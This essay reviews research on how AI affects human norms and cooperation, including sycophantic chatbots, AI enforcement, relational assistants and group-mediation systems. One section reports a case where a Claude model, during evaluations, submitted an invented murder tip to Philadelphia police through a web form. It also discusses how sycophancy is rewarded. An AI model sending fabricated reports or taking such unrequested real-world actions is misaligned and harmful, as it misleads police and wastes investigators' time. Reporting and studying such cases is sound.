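The effects so far concern people's relationships with the person they quarrelled with. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose that chatbots could also change how users treat everyone else. Their norm leakage hypothesis runs as follows:

1. People give chatbots blunt instructions, because courtesy takes effort and doesn't seem to improve the answer.
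2. The chatbot complies, so its user never has to justify a request or make up for being rude.
3. With enough repetition, this way of talking becomes a habit.
4. Chatting with an AI resembles chatting with a person, so the habit carries over into human conversations.

In this account, sycophancy strengthens the process. Users who get used to a capable partner that rarely disagrees may come to find ordinary resistance from other people frustrating. If users also give compliant models high ratings, developers have a reason to train models to comply even more.

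*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence of a carry-over. In two experiments, a total of 1,261 participants spent two and a half minutes working with a partner on a funny caption for a photo. The partner was always GPT-4, but half the participants thought it was a person called Alex. All participants then rated a caption that they believed another participant, Taylor, had written.

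People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.24 when participants thought Taylor would see the rating and 0.21 when they thought Taylor would not. With a difference of 0.24, if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who thought they had worked with an AI would give the lower rating about 57% of the time.

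Participants were also more demanding towards the supposed AI, as the hypothesis predicts, but they were not measurably less polite. Tey and colleagues did not vary how demanding people were, so they can't show that this caused the harsher marks. They also had no comparison group that had worked alone, so we can't tell whether the AI made people harsher or Alex made them kinder.

Participants rated Taylor's caption straight after the chat, and Tey and colleagues leave open how long the effect lasts. Other evidence of carry-over is also short-term, including Harrell and Traeger's finding that people who had played with a bot cooperated less with the next person. Gu and colleagues also cite a study in which unfair treatment by an AI made people less willing to punish human wrongdoers. None of these experiments tests whether months of giving orders to a chatbot change someone's manners, and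 *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* argues that it is unclear whether people's behaviour towards AI assistants affects how they treat others at all.

Gu and colleagues cite a four-week study in which people who used AI more reported socialising less with other people, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show that AI was the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral version, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. But they did not measurably spend less time with others, feel less understood by them or become less humble about their own opinions.

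This supports the idea that an agreeable chatbot can make human company seem less satisfying, but the researchers did not measure whether participants treated anyone worse. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effect is a conjecture and that some people may use a chatbot to practise patience rather than bluntness. Testing the conjecture would require following people for months and asking their friends and colleagues, who would notice a change first.

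## Punishment by bystanders when AI is the wrongdoer or the enforcer

People who tolerate unfairness from an AI might also tolerate more of it from one another. Norms depend partly on punishment by third parties, like the bystanders in Zurich. If dealing with AI makes people less willing to punish, even wrongdoers who have never used an AI would be punished less often.

### After unfair treatment by an AI

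Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Induced Indifference*, tested this in four experiments with 2,425 people. In the first stage, each participant received an unfair share of money or work and had no say in it. The researchers randomly assigned whether an AI or a person had made the decision. In the second stage, the participant decided how to divide rewards in a group that included somebody who had acted unfairly. This wrongdoer was always human and had nothing to do with the first stage. Participants could take a reward and let the wrongdoer have one too, or sacrifice their own reward to punish the wrongdoer.

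These are the shares who chose to punish:

| Experiment | Participants | After an unfair AI | After an unfair person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a (a year before ChatGPT) | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b (a year after ChatGPT) | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The gap was in the same direction every time. It was about 10 percentage points both before and after the release of ChatGPT, so the novelty of AI probably doesn't explain it.

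Punishment was far more common in the later experiments because the choice had changed. From experiment 2a on, the group also included someone who had behaved fairly and who would gain if the participant punished the wrongdoer but lose out otherwise. Many participants may have chosen the punishment option mainly to help this person. The first experiment best isolates willingness to punish, but its statistical evidence is the weakest of the four (P = 0.029).

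In Experiment 3, the unfair decision was about how participants had to spend their time, while the second stage was about money and affected everyone's actual pay. The gap was 13 points, the largest of the four. People were therefore not just applying a lesson about splitting money to another split of money, and the effect persisted when punishing cost them real money.

How much this matters to a wrongdoer depends on how many people would have punished anyway. Suppose five bystanders see someone cheat and each decides independently whether to punish. With the rates from the first experiment, the chance that at least one punishes is 65% if they were all treated unfairly by a person and 46% if they were treated unfairly by an AI. With the rates from experiment 3, it is above 99% in both cases. Real bystanders also watch each other, and the conditional punishers in Li and colleagues' experiment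 punished less when others punished less. A small drop could therefore grow where few people punish to begin with.

### Less blame for a machine

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to blame. In experiments 2a and 2b, participants blamed an AI less than a person for the same unfair treatment. Participants who assigned less blame had less desire to see injustice punished, and those with less desire punished less often. Feier and colleagues found that onlookers were more generous to people whose algorithm had failed them, which also suggests that machines attract less blame.

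The pattern appeared in both samples, which gives the explanation some support. But the researchers varied who made the unfair decision and only measured blame, so something else about dealing with an AI could have lowered both blame and punishment. A study could test this by varying blame directly, for instance by telling some participants that a manager had set the AI to favour certain people. If lower blame explains the lower punishment, those participants should punish later wrongdoers about as often as participants who were treated unfairly by a person.

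The name "AI-induced indifference" also implies more than the experiments show. In an article for The Conversation, Cian, Longoni and Kyung, three of the researchers, describe people as becoming desensitised to bad behaviour. Yet each experiment compares an unfair AI with an unfair person. The AI may have dulled people's sense of justice, or the unfair person may have made them angry, so that they punished the next wrongdoer partly for something that wrongdoer hadn't done. Either way, the experiments suggest that if AI takes over decisions that people now make unfairly, wrongdoers will be punished less afterwards. They don't show whether punishment would fall below the level among people who had been treated fairly all along.

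Cian and colleagues mention whistleblowing and consumer boycotts as everyday examples of such punishment. They ask whether a worker who gets an unfair shift from an AI becomes less likely to report a dishonest co-worker. Reporting a co-worker is very different from choosing between two ways of dividing rewards, since a whistleblower may lose a job and usually has weeks to think about it.

They also recommend that companies disclose where their AI might make unfair decisions, so that people can challenge the outcomes. This might help the person with the bad shift, but it probably wouldn't restore the missing blame, because participants in the experiments already knew that an AI had decided. If the blame explanation is right, naming a person who answers for the AI's decisions would be more useful.

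### A punisher that pays nothing

AI could also do the punishing. This is attractive partly because it might solve second-order free riding, in which people who punish at their own expense do worse than those who leave it to others. A machine can keep punishing indefinitely because it has no earnings to lose and its program doesn't change when somebody else does better.

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) argue in *Discriminatory or Samaritan* that an AI that loses nothing by punishing effectively solves the dilemma. In their evolutionary model, people play single prisoner's dilemmas with each other and with AI agents. Each person always cooperates or always defects, but occasionally compares earnings with another player and switches to that player's behaviour with a probability that depends on who earns more. The AI agents never switch. "Samaritan" agents cooperate with everybody, while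 "discriminatory" agents cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors, whom they always identify correctly.

Let α be the share of agents that are AI, and take the usual cost c and benefit b. When a cooperator meets another person, she earns c less than a defector would have, since people in this model treat everyone alike. When she meets a discriminatory AI, she earns b − c and a defector earns nothing. Cooperating is therefore better on average if

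α(b − c) > (1 − α)c, which simplifies to α > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of all agents have to be AI, the same threshold as for direct reciprocity.

Samaritan agents give nobody a reason to cooperate, because they help defectors as well. They work only as an example that people might copy. Booker and colleagues use a parameter β for how strongly earnings influence copying. At β = 0.1, a defector who compares himself with a cooperator earning one point less still copies the cooperator 48% of the time. At β = 5, he does so less than 1% of the time. For a very large population, their equations imply that everyone ends up cooperating if the share of Samaritans is above 1 − e^(−βc). (The paper's own simplified formula for this threshold is different, and doesn't follow from the line before it.) With b = 3 and c = 1, the shares of AI needed for everyone to cooperate are:

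| Influence of earnings (β) | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 33% |

In Booker and colleagues' calculations for 100 people, Samaritans also did better when people gave little attention to earnings, which the researchers call a slow-moving society, and discriminatory agents did better when people gave earnings a lot of attention, which they call a fast-moving one. The results were similar when people interacted only with their neighbours on a grid, and in preliminary simulations of a network where a few people have many contacts.

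The success of the Samaritans is hard to apply to real communities because it requires people to copy lower earners almost as readily as higher earners, and to treat a program as a role model. The case for discriminatory agents rests on an ordinary incentive, but the agents must judge people accurately. If the AI mistook one person in ten for the opposite type, the threshold would become c/(0.8b), and the required share of AI would rise from 33% to 42%.

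The model also doesn't show that AI removes second-order free riding. The people in it can't punish anyone, so nobody can leave the punishing to others. And the AI's only penalty is to withhold help, which takes fewer resources than giving it. Fining someone or banning them from a platform takes more work, because somebody has to investigate, hear appeals and correct mistakes. Even if the software costs next to nothing to run, a community still has to pay for this work, and each member would rather the others paid. Communities solved this problem long before AI by collecting taxes or fees for courts and police. An automated enforcer could make such institutions much cheaper, which would be valuable.

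### Whom offenders would rather face

People might still reject penalties from a machine. A public goods experiment tested this by letting offenders choose who would punish them. Participants played 20 rounds in groups of five, which were reshuffled before each round. Four members had 200 points each, and every point they contributed gave half a point to each of the four. The fifth was an observer who contributed nothing. Anyone who contributed less than the full 200 faced a penalty and chose whether the computer or the observer would impose it.

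The experiment had three versions:

- **One known penalty.** The computer and the observer both had to follow the same table. Someone who gave 100 points, for example, lost 95. Holding back those 100 points had gained them only 50, so it didn't pay.
- **Two possible penalties.** Someone who gave 100 points lost either 95 or 150. The computer picked between the two tables at random, while the observer could choose.
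- **Unknown penalties.** Participants knew only that they would lose some points.

Offenders preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be and had held back a lot. A human judge who sees that someone gave nothing might well choose the harsher of the two possible penalties, whereas the computer offers an even chance of the milder one. The preference may therefore reflect fear of an angry judge more than trust in the computer. The human judges were usually reluctant to hand the decision to the algorithm, but less so when they had no discretion over the penalty.

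Participants generally found penalties from the computer about as fair as penalties from a person. The one clear exception was that, when two penalties were possible, participants rated the milder one as fairer if the observer had imposed it than if the computer had (P = 0.0002). The offender lost the same number of points either way, but only the observer had chosen to be lenient. The difference did not appear when the observer had no choice, or when participants couldn't see the alternative penalty. People seem to give credit for leniency only when someone could have been harsher and chose not to be.

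This result is mildly encouraging for automated enforcement, which the Turkana answers had cast doubt on. But the players knew the rule from the start, and the computer had exact data on what everyone had given. Players could also choose their judge, which real offenders can rarely do. The experiment also can't show whether automation relieves people of the burden of punishing, because the observer had to punish and lost nothing by doing so.

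### Whether people would stop enforcing norms themselves

Even if automated enforcement were cheap, accurate and widely accepted, it could do harm by displacing the enforcement that people now do themselves. None of the experiments above tested this. The closest evidence comes from studies of human institutions, and it is mixed.

The best-known warning is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a 10-shekel fine for parents more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups increased and eventually almost doubled. When the centres dropped the fine some weeks later, late pick-ups stayed at the higher rate. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to impose on the teacher, and that the fine turned her extra time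 into a service they could buy.

Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017) found a more favourable effect in *From good institutions to generous citizens*. They had Americans play a repeated public goods game and varied how well a central institution punished people who gave little. Those who had played under an effective institution were later more generous to a stranger when nobody could punish them. However, the institution had no significant effect on whether they would themselves pay to punish selfish people.

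The two results are compatible. The Haifa fine was small enough to be worth paying, so it put a price on lateness without preventing it. The computer in the public goods experiment took away more than offenders had gained, so its penalty was hard to treat as a price. An institution that makes free riding unprofitable gives people practice in cooperating, and some of that habit may carry over. On this reading, an AI that issues small penalties for every minor lapse is more worrying than one that makes lapses unprofitable, because people may come to treat the small penalties as prices.

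Both studies involved human institutions, so applying either to AI is an inference, but the effects of AI could be worse. Parents in Haifa still had to face the teacher, which might have embarrassed some of them. A camera that charges people automatically removes that encounter.

Li and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of what a community could lose. A community with 30% unconditional and 50% conditional punishers just met the model's condition for lasting cooperation, with a sum of 55% where more than 50% was needed. If a machine took over punishment and a third of the unconditional punishers lost the habit, the sum would fall to 45%. Nobody would notice as long as the machine worked. But the community would have too few punishers to deal with misconduct the machine couldn't detect, or to take over if somebody switched it off.

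An AI enforcer won't necessarily displace punishment by bystanders. The players in Makovi and colleagues' experiment rarely used their power to punish, so rare punishment in a community doesn't prove that its people have lost the ability to punish. Researchers could test for displacement by having some groups play under an AI enforcer, others under a human one and others under none, then removing the enforcer and letting the players punish each other at their own expense. If the groups that had relied on the AI punished less than those that had never had an enforcer, that would be direct evidence of displacement.

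### A murder tip from a model

Bystanders can also enforce a norm by reporting what they saw and leaving the punishment to an institution. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a tip about a murder it could not have witnessed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site with a tip form.

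Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip and Anthropic's account of it. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

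Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended behaviour, including the submission of a sensitive form, and says that the instances it found had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the form, which was a tip about an unsolved case. Fortune reports that police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic believes that the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The police still objected that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

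Police can't see whether a witness is sincere, but they can consider what the witness gives up and risks by coming forward. A human witness gives up at least some time, may have to testify, and may have reason to fear the person they accuse. Someone who makes up a story also risks prosecution if the police identify them. Because of these burdens and risks, a human witness's willingness to come forward is evidence that they have something to report. The model's tip didn't provide this evidence, because the model had not witnessed anything and risked nothing by sending it.

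The damage would come mostly from the number of false tips. Suppose 20 people contact detectives about a case, half of them saw something useful, and each tip takes an hour to check. The detectives spend two hours for every useful tip. If software adds 180 invented tips, they spend 20 hours for every useful one and may stop checking those that look unpromising. Real witnesses would then be less likely to be heard, even though they are as honest as before. Philadelphia received only one tip from the model, so this is a risk rather than what happened there.

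The spam mark shows that screening can work, but this message was easy to catch because it was vague and gave no way to reply. A filter strict enough to stop more convincing false tips would probably also stop some genuine anonymous ones. Requiring a name would again give accusers something to lose, but it would deter the witnesses who have the most to fear from the killer.

Another option is to hold the AI's operator responsible, and here the police had a company to blame. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. In that respect, this case is better than that of MJ Rathbun, whose operator stayed anonymous. But the police learned where the tip came from only because Anthropic found it in late September and told them in October. An operator who never checked, or who found the tip and didn't report it, would have faced no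 criticism.

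## Assistants built for a pair or a group rather than one person

A chatbot that takes Jon's side in his quarrel with Mara serves only him, although its advice affects them both. Relational assistance is AI help that accounts for the relationship between the parties as well as the user. Some systems have no single user and instead draft statements for a group to agree on, or corrections that people on opposing sides have to approve.

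### Suggestions that depend on the partner

Claggett, Kraut and Shirado (2025), in *Relational AI*, compared an assistant built for one person with one built for a pair. They surveyed 482 people about their views, then paired each person to chat with someone who shared those views (in-group) or someone who didn't (out-group). Some participants wrote unaided, while others saw messages suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4. Personalised suggestions followed the user's views and way of talking. Relational suggestions used a style that depended on whether the partner was in-group or out-group, which the system knew from both people's survey answers. After the chat, each pair played a prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers recorded whether both cooperated.

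People usually cooperate more with those who share their views. Personalised help widened this gap, while relational help raised cooperation between people with differing views to the level of like-minded pairs. The gap may have widened because like-minded pairs cooperated more, rather than because opponents cooperated less. In his summary of the results, Shirado says that relational help changed how people said things, not what they said. If so, it helped users cooperate without giving up their opinions.

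The two assistants differed mainly in whether the model had any information about the partner. Both ran on the same model, made suggestions to one person, and left that person to decide what to send, so the comparison bears directly on whom an assistant should serve. Taking the partner into account also helped the user, because both players earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

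However, a player who sounds friendly and then defects on a cooperator does even better, and relational suggestions would help him sound friendly. Since more out-group pairs ended with both players cooperating, the warmer tone can't have been mainly a way to trick partners into cooperating. But these were short chats between strangers, and people who used such an assistant for months might learn to exploit it or to distrust messages that sound like its suggestions. GPT-4 is also an old model now. And the system had both people's survey answers, whereas an everyday assistant would have to ask about the partner's views or guess them.

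AI help with messages does not generally raise cooperation. In *Just You, Me, and ChatGPT*, a Princeton thesis, players exchanged messages before a game, and a language model edited the messages in some groups. Editing lowered earnings in games that depended on trust, most of all in prisoner's dilemmas where defecting was especially tempting. It made no overall difference in coordination games, where the players' interests align. But editing raised earnings when the original messages were in poor English. A model that only polishes the wording may remove some of the clues people use to decide whom to trust, much as it does in apologies and application letters.

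### Who stays in the conversation

Politeness between opponents matters less if one of them then leaves the conversation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) tested whether an assistant affects whom people keep talking to. The study involved 80 online sessions with 711 people in the United States. In each session, participants discussed a political topic on which they disagreed, in chat rooms that began with three or four people. They could stay, move to another room or open a new one after each of four three-minute rounds.

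In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages to participants. For individual assistance, the researchers gave it only the user's stance and told it to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)". For relational assistance, they also gave it the stances of the others in the room and told it to acknowledge their points and look for common ground. In later sessions, participants saw only a line on the screen, instead of suggestions, advising them to do the same themselves.

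The main outcome was the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a room. It is 1 if everyone talks only to people with the same opinion and about 0 if people mix at random. These are the estimated differences from sessions without any help:

| Type of help | Segregation, change per round | Positive tone of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Individual suggestions | −0.010 (could be chance) | +0.048 |
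| Relational suggestions | −0.056 | +0.136 |
| Written advice only | +0.0005 (could be chance) | +0.036 |

With relational suggestions, segregation had fallen by 0.135 by the end. People rarely changed their minds, and they switched rooms about as often as people without help, so the difference came from which rooms they moved to. Without help, people's messages became less positive as the opinions in their room grew further apart. Relational suggestions largely prevented this. Individual suggestions made people send up to 38% more messages, but the average opinions in different rooms drifted apart faster than without help.

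The individual assistant was deliberately divisive, which few people ask for in a chatbot, so the experiment is better evidence for relational help than against ordinary personal assistants. The comparison with written advice is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran the written-advice sessions about nine months after the others and did not randomly assign people between the two sets. Advice alone would still plausibly do less, since most people know they should acknowledge the other side's point but find it hard to do during an argument.

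Nobody in these chats had to give anything up for anyone else, so the experiment did not measure cooperation. The experiment is still relevant to reputation, because opponents who stop talking are less likely to learn whom they can trust on the other side. But Huq and colleagues warn that more mixing isn't always good. It can keep people in contact with someone who harasses them, and an assistant that favours a cooperative tone may smooth over disagreements that people need to have.

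### Statements for a whole group

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced in 2024, writes for a group instead of for any one member. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher known for his theory of how people reach understanding through discussion. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describe its parts, which work in this order:

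1. Each member writes down an opinion on the question.
2. A language model drafts several candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system picks one that it expects to have broad support.
4. Members read the statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The first model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the system chooses again.

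The third step needs a rule for turning several rankings into one choice. Suppose five neighbours disagree about leaf blowers. Three rank a ban first, then limited hours, then no rule. The other two rank these options in the reverse order. Counting first choices gives a ban, while a rule that avoids everyone's last choice gives limited hours. Both answers are technically valid, so whoever builds the system has to decide how much a strongly opposed minority should count. Palomo Hernández argues more generally that such systems' targets, training data and methods of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

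*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that in a large British study, just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no difference. The paper also reports that the machine's statements took account of dissenting views and didn't simply side with the majority. Huq and colleagues recount that group members agreed more and were less divided after the machine's mediation, but not after only reading one another's opinions, so exposure to other views can't explain the whole effect.

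Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. This is a fair objection to a system that always returns a single agreed text. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues describe a more flexible version, whose statements can also record where the group agrees and where it disagrees. The neighbours could then settle everything else and vote on the ban.

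The machine also doesn't inform anyone. *Democratic AI is Possible* notes that it looks for common ground among people who are already informed, so if a group shares a misconception, the machine could produce a well-written statement of it. The machine doesn't save participants much work either. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. That paper explores handing this work to AI representatives. This would save time, but people who rely on a representative may never hear the argument that would have changed their minds.

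Approving a statement is also much easier than keeping to it. Neighbours who have agreed on hours for leaf blowers may still use them outside those hours. Publishing an agreement could help with enforcement, because people would learn what others consider right, but Makovi and colleagues found only weak evidence that such information helps. Researchers have yet to test whether people follow a norm more closely because an AI mediator helped them write it.

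### Corrections that opposing readers accept

Community Notes is a much larger system in which AI writes notes and people decide which are helpful. Users of the social network X can propose a note under a misleading post and rate notes that others propose. X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

To find such notes, the software looks at who rated what. In a simplified form, it predicts each rating as

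baseline + h + v × s,

where h is the note's helpfulness score, v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. Nobody enters the viewpoints. The software estimates them from the pattern of ratings, along with h and s, by a method called matrix factorisation.

Suppose "helpful" counts as 1, "not helpful" as 0, the baseline is 0.4, and raters have a viewpoint of either 1 or −1. Everyone on the first side finds note A helpful and everyone on the second side doesn't. The equations are then 0.4 + h + s = 1 and 0.4 + h − s = 0, which give h = 0.1 and s = 0.5. Note B gets an average of 0.9 from both sides, so h = 0.5 and s = 0. If 80% of the raters belong to the first side, a simple average gives A 0.8 and B 0.9, which makes the notes look almost equally good. The helpfulness scores of 0.1 and 0.5 separate them clearly, because the software attributes most of A's support to its slant. (The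 real system also allows for lenient and strict raters, and it marks down notes with few ratings.)

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, while leaving all the rating to people. The models would learn from the ratings. X has since built several versions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes one in which an experienced contributor flags a post and a language model drafts a note using the post, the comments and any existing notes. Automatic checks remove spam and drafts that seem inaccurate. Contributors then rate the note and suggest changes, and the model revises it. A note needs at least five ratings before the software can score it, and its status becomes final after two weeks without a change.

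The results so far are good but mixed. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 13.1% of notes from its language-model writer reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. But raters rejected fewer of the model's notes, and the average helpfulness scores were almost the same (0.24 and 0.25). The model tended to submit later and so collected fewer ratings, which the software penalises, and this may explain much of its lower success rate.

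The same model nevertheless had a higher success rate than 84.7% of human writers. Both results can hold because the first comparison averages over notes, while this one ranks writers. If a minority of skilled people write a large share of the notes, human notes can do better on average than the model's even though most human writers do worse.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) presents X's tools for AI writers and reports that AI notes improved speed, made more efficient use of ratings, and increased the number of helpful notes shown. It also cites an article from the outlet Indicator whose headline says that eight AI bots now write half of all Community Notes.

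With so few bots writing so much, raters' time limits how many notes get enough ratings. If contributors supply 1,000 ratings, 100 notes would get ten each on average, but 400 notes would get only 2.5 each, and many would never reach the minimum of five. The reported gain in efficiency suggests that this hasn't happened yet. Raters can also choose only among the notes that somebody writes, so a subject that all eight bots handle badly could go uncorrected even if the rating works perfectly.

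Still, this arrangement avoids some of the danger of relying on a single AI judge, whose mistakes everyone would share. People with different biases have to approve a note before X shows it. This guards against slant but doesn't directly test truth, so a false claim that both sides find plausible could pass. Training models on the ratings might make this more likely if the models learn what persuades everybody. But rewarding approval from both sides is at least a better incentive than rewarding only the user's approval, which encourages sycophancy.

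### An AI that joins the team

An AI can also take part in a conversation under its own name. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students, according to *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* by the consultant Graffius (2026). The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, playing a teammate called Clever Lamarr. Every team spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue.

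The AI talked more than anyone else and contributed the least new information. Students in teams with the AI responded less to each other than students in all-human teams did, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated a conversation. These differences appeared early in the session.

Part of the result may come from the number of people in each team, since students in all-human teams had two others to talk to and students in mixed teams had one. Graffius raises this problem and notes that the researchers used measures per student to reduce it, but such measures can't make up for having one fewer person to talk to. Teams of two students without an AI would have made a useful comparison. So would teams whose third student talked as much as Clever Lamarr, since a person who fills the chat with repetition might also leave the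 others feeling ignored. Graffius is also right that one cheap, talkative model can't represent AI teammates in general.

Other studies suggest that the pattern isn't limited to this model, though. Park and Nixon (2025) found that a GPT-4 teammate took over much of the intellectual leadership in group problem-solving. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI that shared the controls with people spoke more often and for longer than its human teammates, but all-human teams communicated more overall than teams with the AI. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) offers a possible reason. People who work together have to build rapport, support one another and make up after conflicts, and an AI needs none of this. A team that spends its time interacting with the AI may therefore get less practice at making up after conflicts, which keeps people cooperating.

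The relational assistant in Huq and colleagues' experiment seems to have had the opposite effect, and the amount of AI text can't easily explain why. The assistant wrote 37% of all messages in its groups, and people sent nearly all the suggestions they used without editing them. They also wrote fewer messages of their own than people without help. A more likely explanation is that a person still sent every message. Replies went to somebody who could answer back, take offence or leave the room, and any goodwill a message earned went to a member of the group, whereas the credit for Clever Lamarr's good points went to a program.

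The drawback is that a person may get credit for patience that the AI supplied. An AI speaking under its own name at least makes clear who is talking, and it can do some things that suggestions can't. In *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, 2026), students worked on a task while an AI presented the views of a group they did not belong to. Compared with students who read those views in a document, they showed only a tendency to become less anxious about the other group and better at seeing its perspective. Reading the document did more to make students want future contact with the group, which counts against the AI if the aim is for the two groups to meet.

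These studies used different tasks, models and measures, so it is still unclear whether it matters who appears to be speaking. Researchers could test this by giving the same AI-written messages to two sets of groups, as private suggestions in one set and under the AI's own name in the other. If people responded less to one another only when the AI spoke under its own name, the problem would be its presence as an extra participant. If they did so in both sets, relational assistants would also make people respond less to one another, and the effect would be harder to notice.

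## The proposal to align AI with communities and their institutions

Relational assistants take account of the other people in a conversation, but a user's conduct often affects people outside it. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks developers should align AI with the processes by which communities decide what conduct is acceptable, rather than with individual preferences.

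### Shared judgments rather than stored preferences

In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, Hadfield (2025) describes current alignment methods as a kind of extraction. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a model on the choices, or they treat a document, such as a constitution, as a record of what people value and train on that. She objects that neither method matches how people come to agree on acceptable conduct.

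Hadfield's own account starts with early human groups. One person can gather berries while another fetches water only if each can count on a share of both. That requires rules and agreement on what breaks them. Small groups settled such questions by talking around the fire. Larger and more varied groups disagreed more often, so they turned to elders and later to courts and legislatures. Hadfield calls all of these normative institutions, meaning settled processes by which a group decides what conduct is acceptable. She adds that cultural group selection favoured groups whose institutions kept rules predictable but could still change them.

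On this view, people's values come largely from these processes, and a survey of individuals records only the values they held when they were asked. Hadfield's example is mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic, when ideas of acceptable behaviour changed quickly.

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, which Hadfield wrote with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest version of the argument. Most theories of norms focus on explaining why people comply, but this one first explains why they punish, because even selfish people will avoid acts that others reliably punish. Institutions get everyone to punish the same acts by classifying acts as punishable or not. A chief's ruling, for example, has authority only because everyone expects everyone else to act on it. Ordinary people will back such rulings only if they are stable, general,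 clear and impartial, which is close to what legal philosophers mean by the rule of law.

Hadfield uses an example from AI safety to explain why a written list of goals can't align an AI. A robot that is rewarded for each box it carries across a room knocks over a vase in its path, because nothing in its training covered vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover vases either would walk around it, because she can imagine her employer docking her pay or her friends hearing that she broke it. Constitutions have similar gaps. A promise of "due process" means little without courts, rules of evidence and a way of choosing judges.

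### Competence and compliance

Hadfield wants AI to have what she calls normative competence, the ability to notice social penalties, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. This is different from knowing a list of norms. She claims a person placed in any human community, in any period, could work out its rules by watching.

Watching for punishment matters because stated rules and enforced rules differ. A sign may forbid cycling in a park where nobody minds cyclists, while people who jump a queue there get angry looks even though no sign mentions queueing. A newcomer who reads only the sign will wrongly expect cyclists to be punished and won't learn the rule about queueing.

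The paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes competence from compliance. A competent agent avoids penalties, whereas a compliant one follows the rules even when nobody would catch it breaking them. The proposed measure of compliance counts how many more punishable acts an agent commits than a rule-follower would, whether or not anyone sees them. The idea comes from Adam Smith, who thought moral people judge themselves as an impartial spectator would and try not to deserve blame even when they could escape it.

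Hadfield and her co-authors also want AI agents to help punish misconduct, for example by refusing to buy from a firm that ignores court orders. If AI agents replace human trading partners and overlook misconduct, people have less reason to behave well.

### Arbitrary rules as a test

Arbitrary rules, which Hadfield and her colleagues call silly rules, show whether an agent has learned from the community or is relying on what it already knew. An agent could guess that a village expects people to share food, but it would have to learn the village's dress code.

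Silly rules may also be useful to the groups that have them. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) explains this idea, which goes back to *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). The more rules a group has, the more chances its members have to see whether others still follow and enforce them. A village may go a year without a theft, but if everyone greets their neighbours in a set way each morning, a newcomer can learn within days whether people object when somebody breaks a rule.

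In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI agent could learn which authority a group respects. They put a GPT-4 agent into a simulated farming community where chieftains announced which fruit to pick. The other agents followed fixed rules and criticised anyone who picked a fruit the community considered wrong. In one experiment, these agents all ignored the only chieftain. In another, they all followed the same one of several chieftains.

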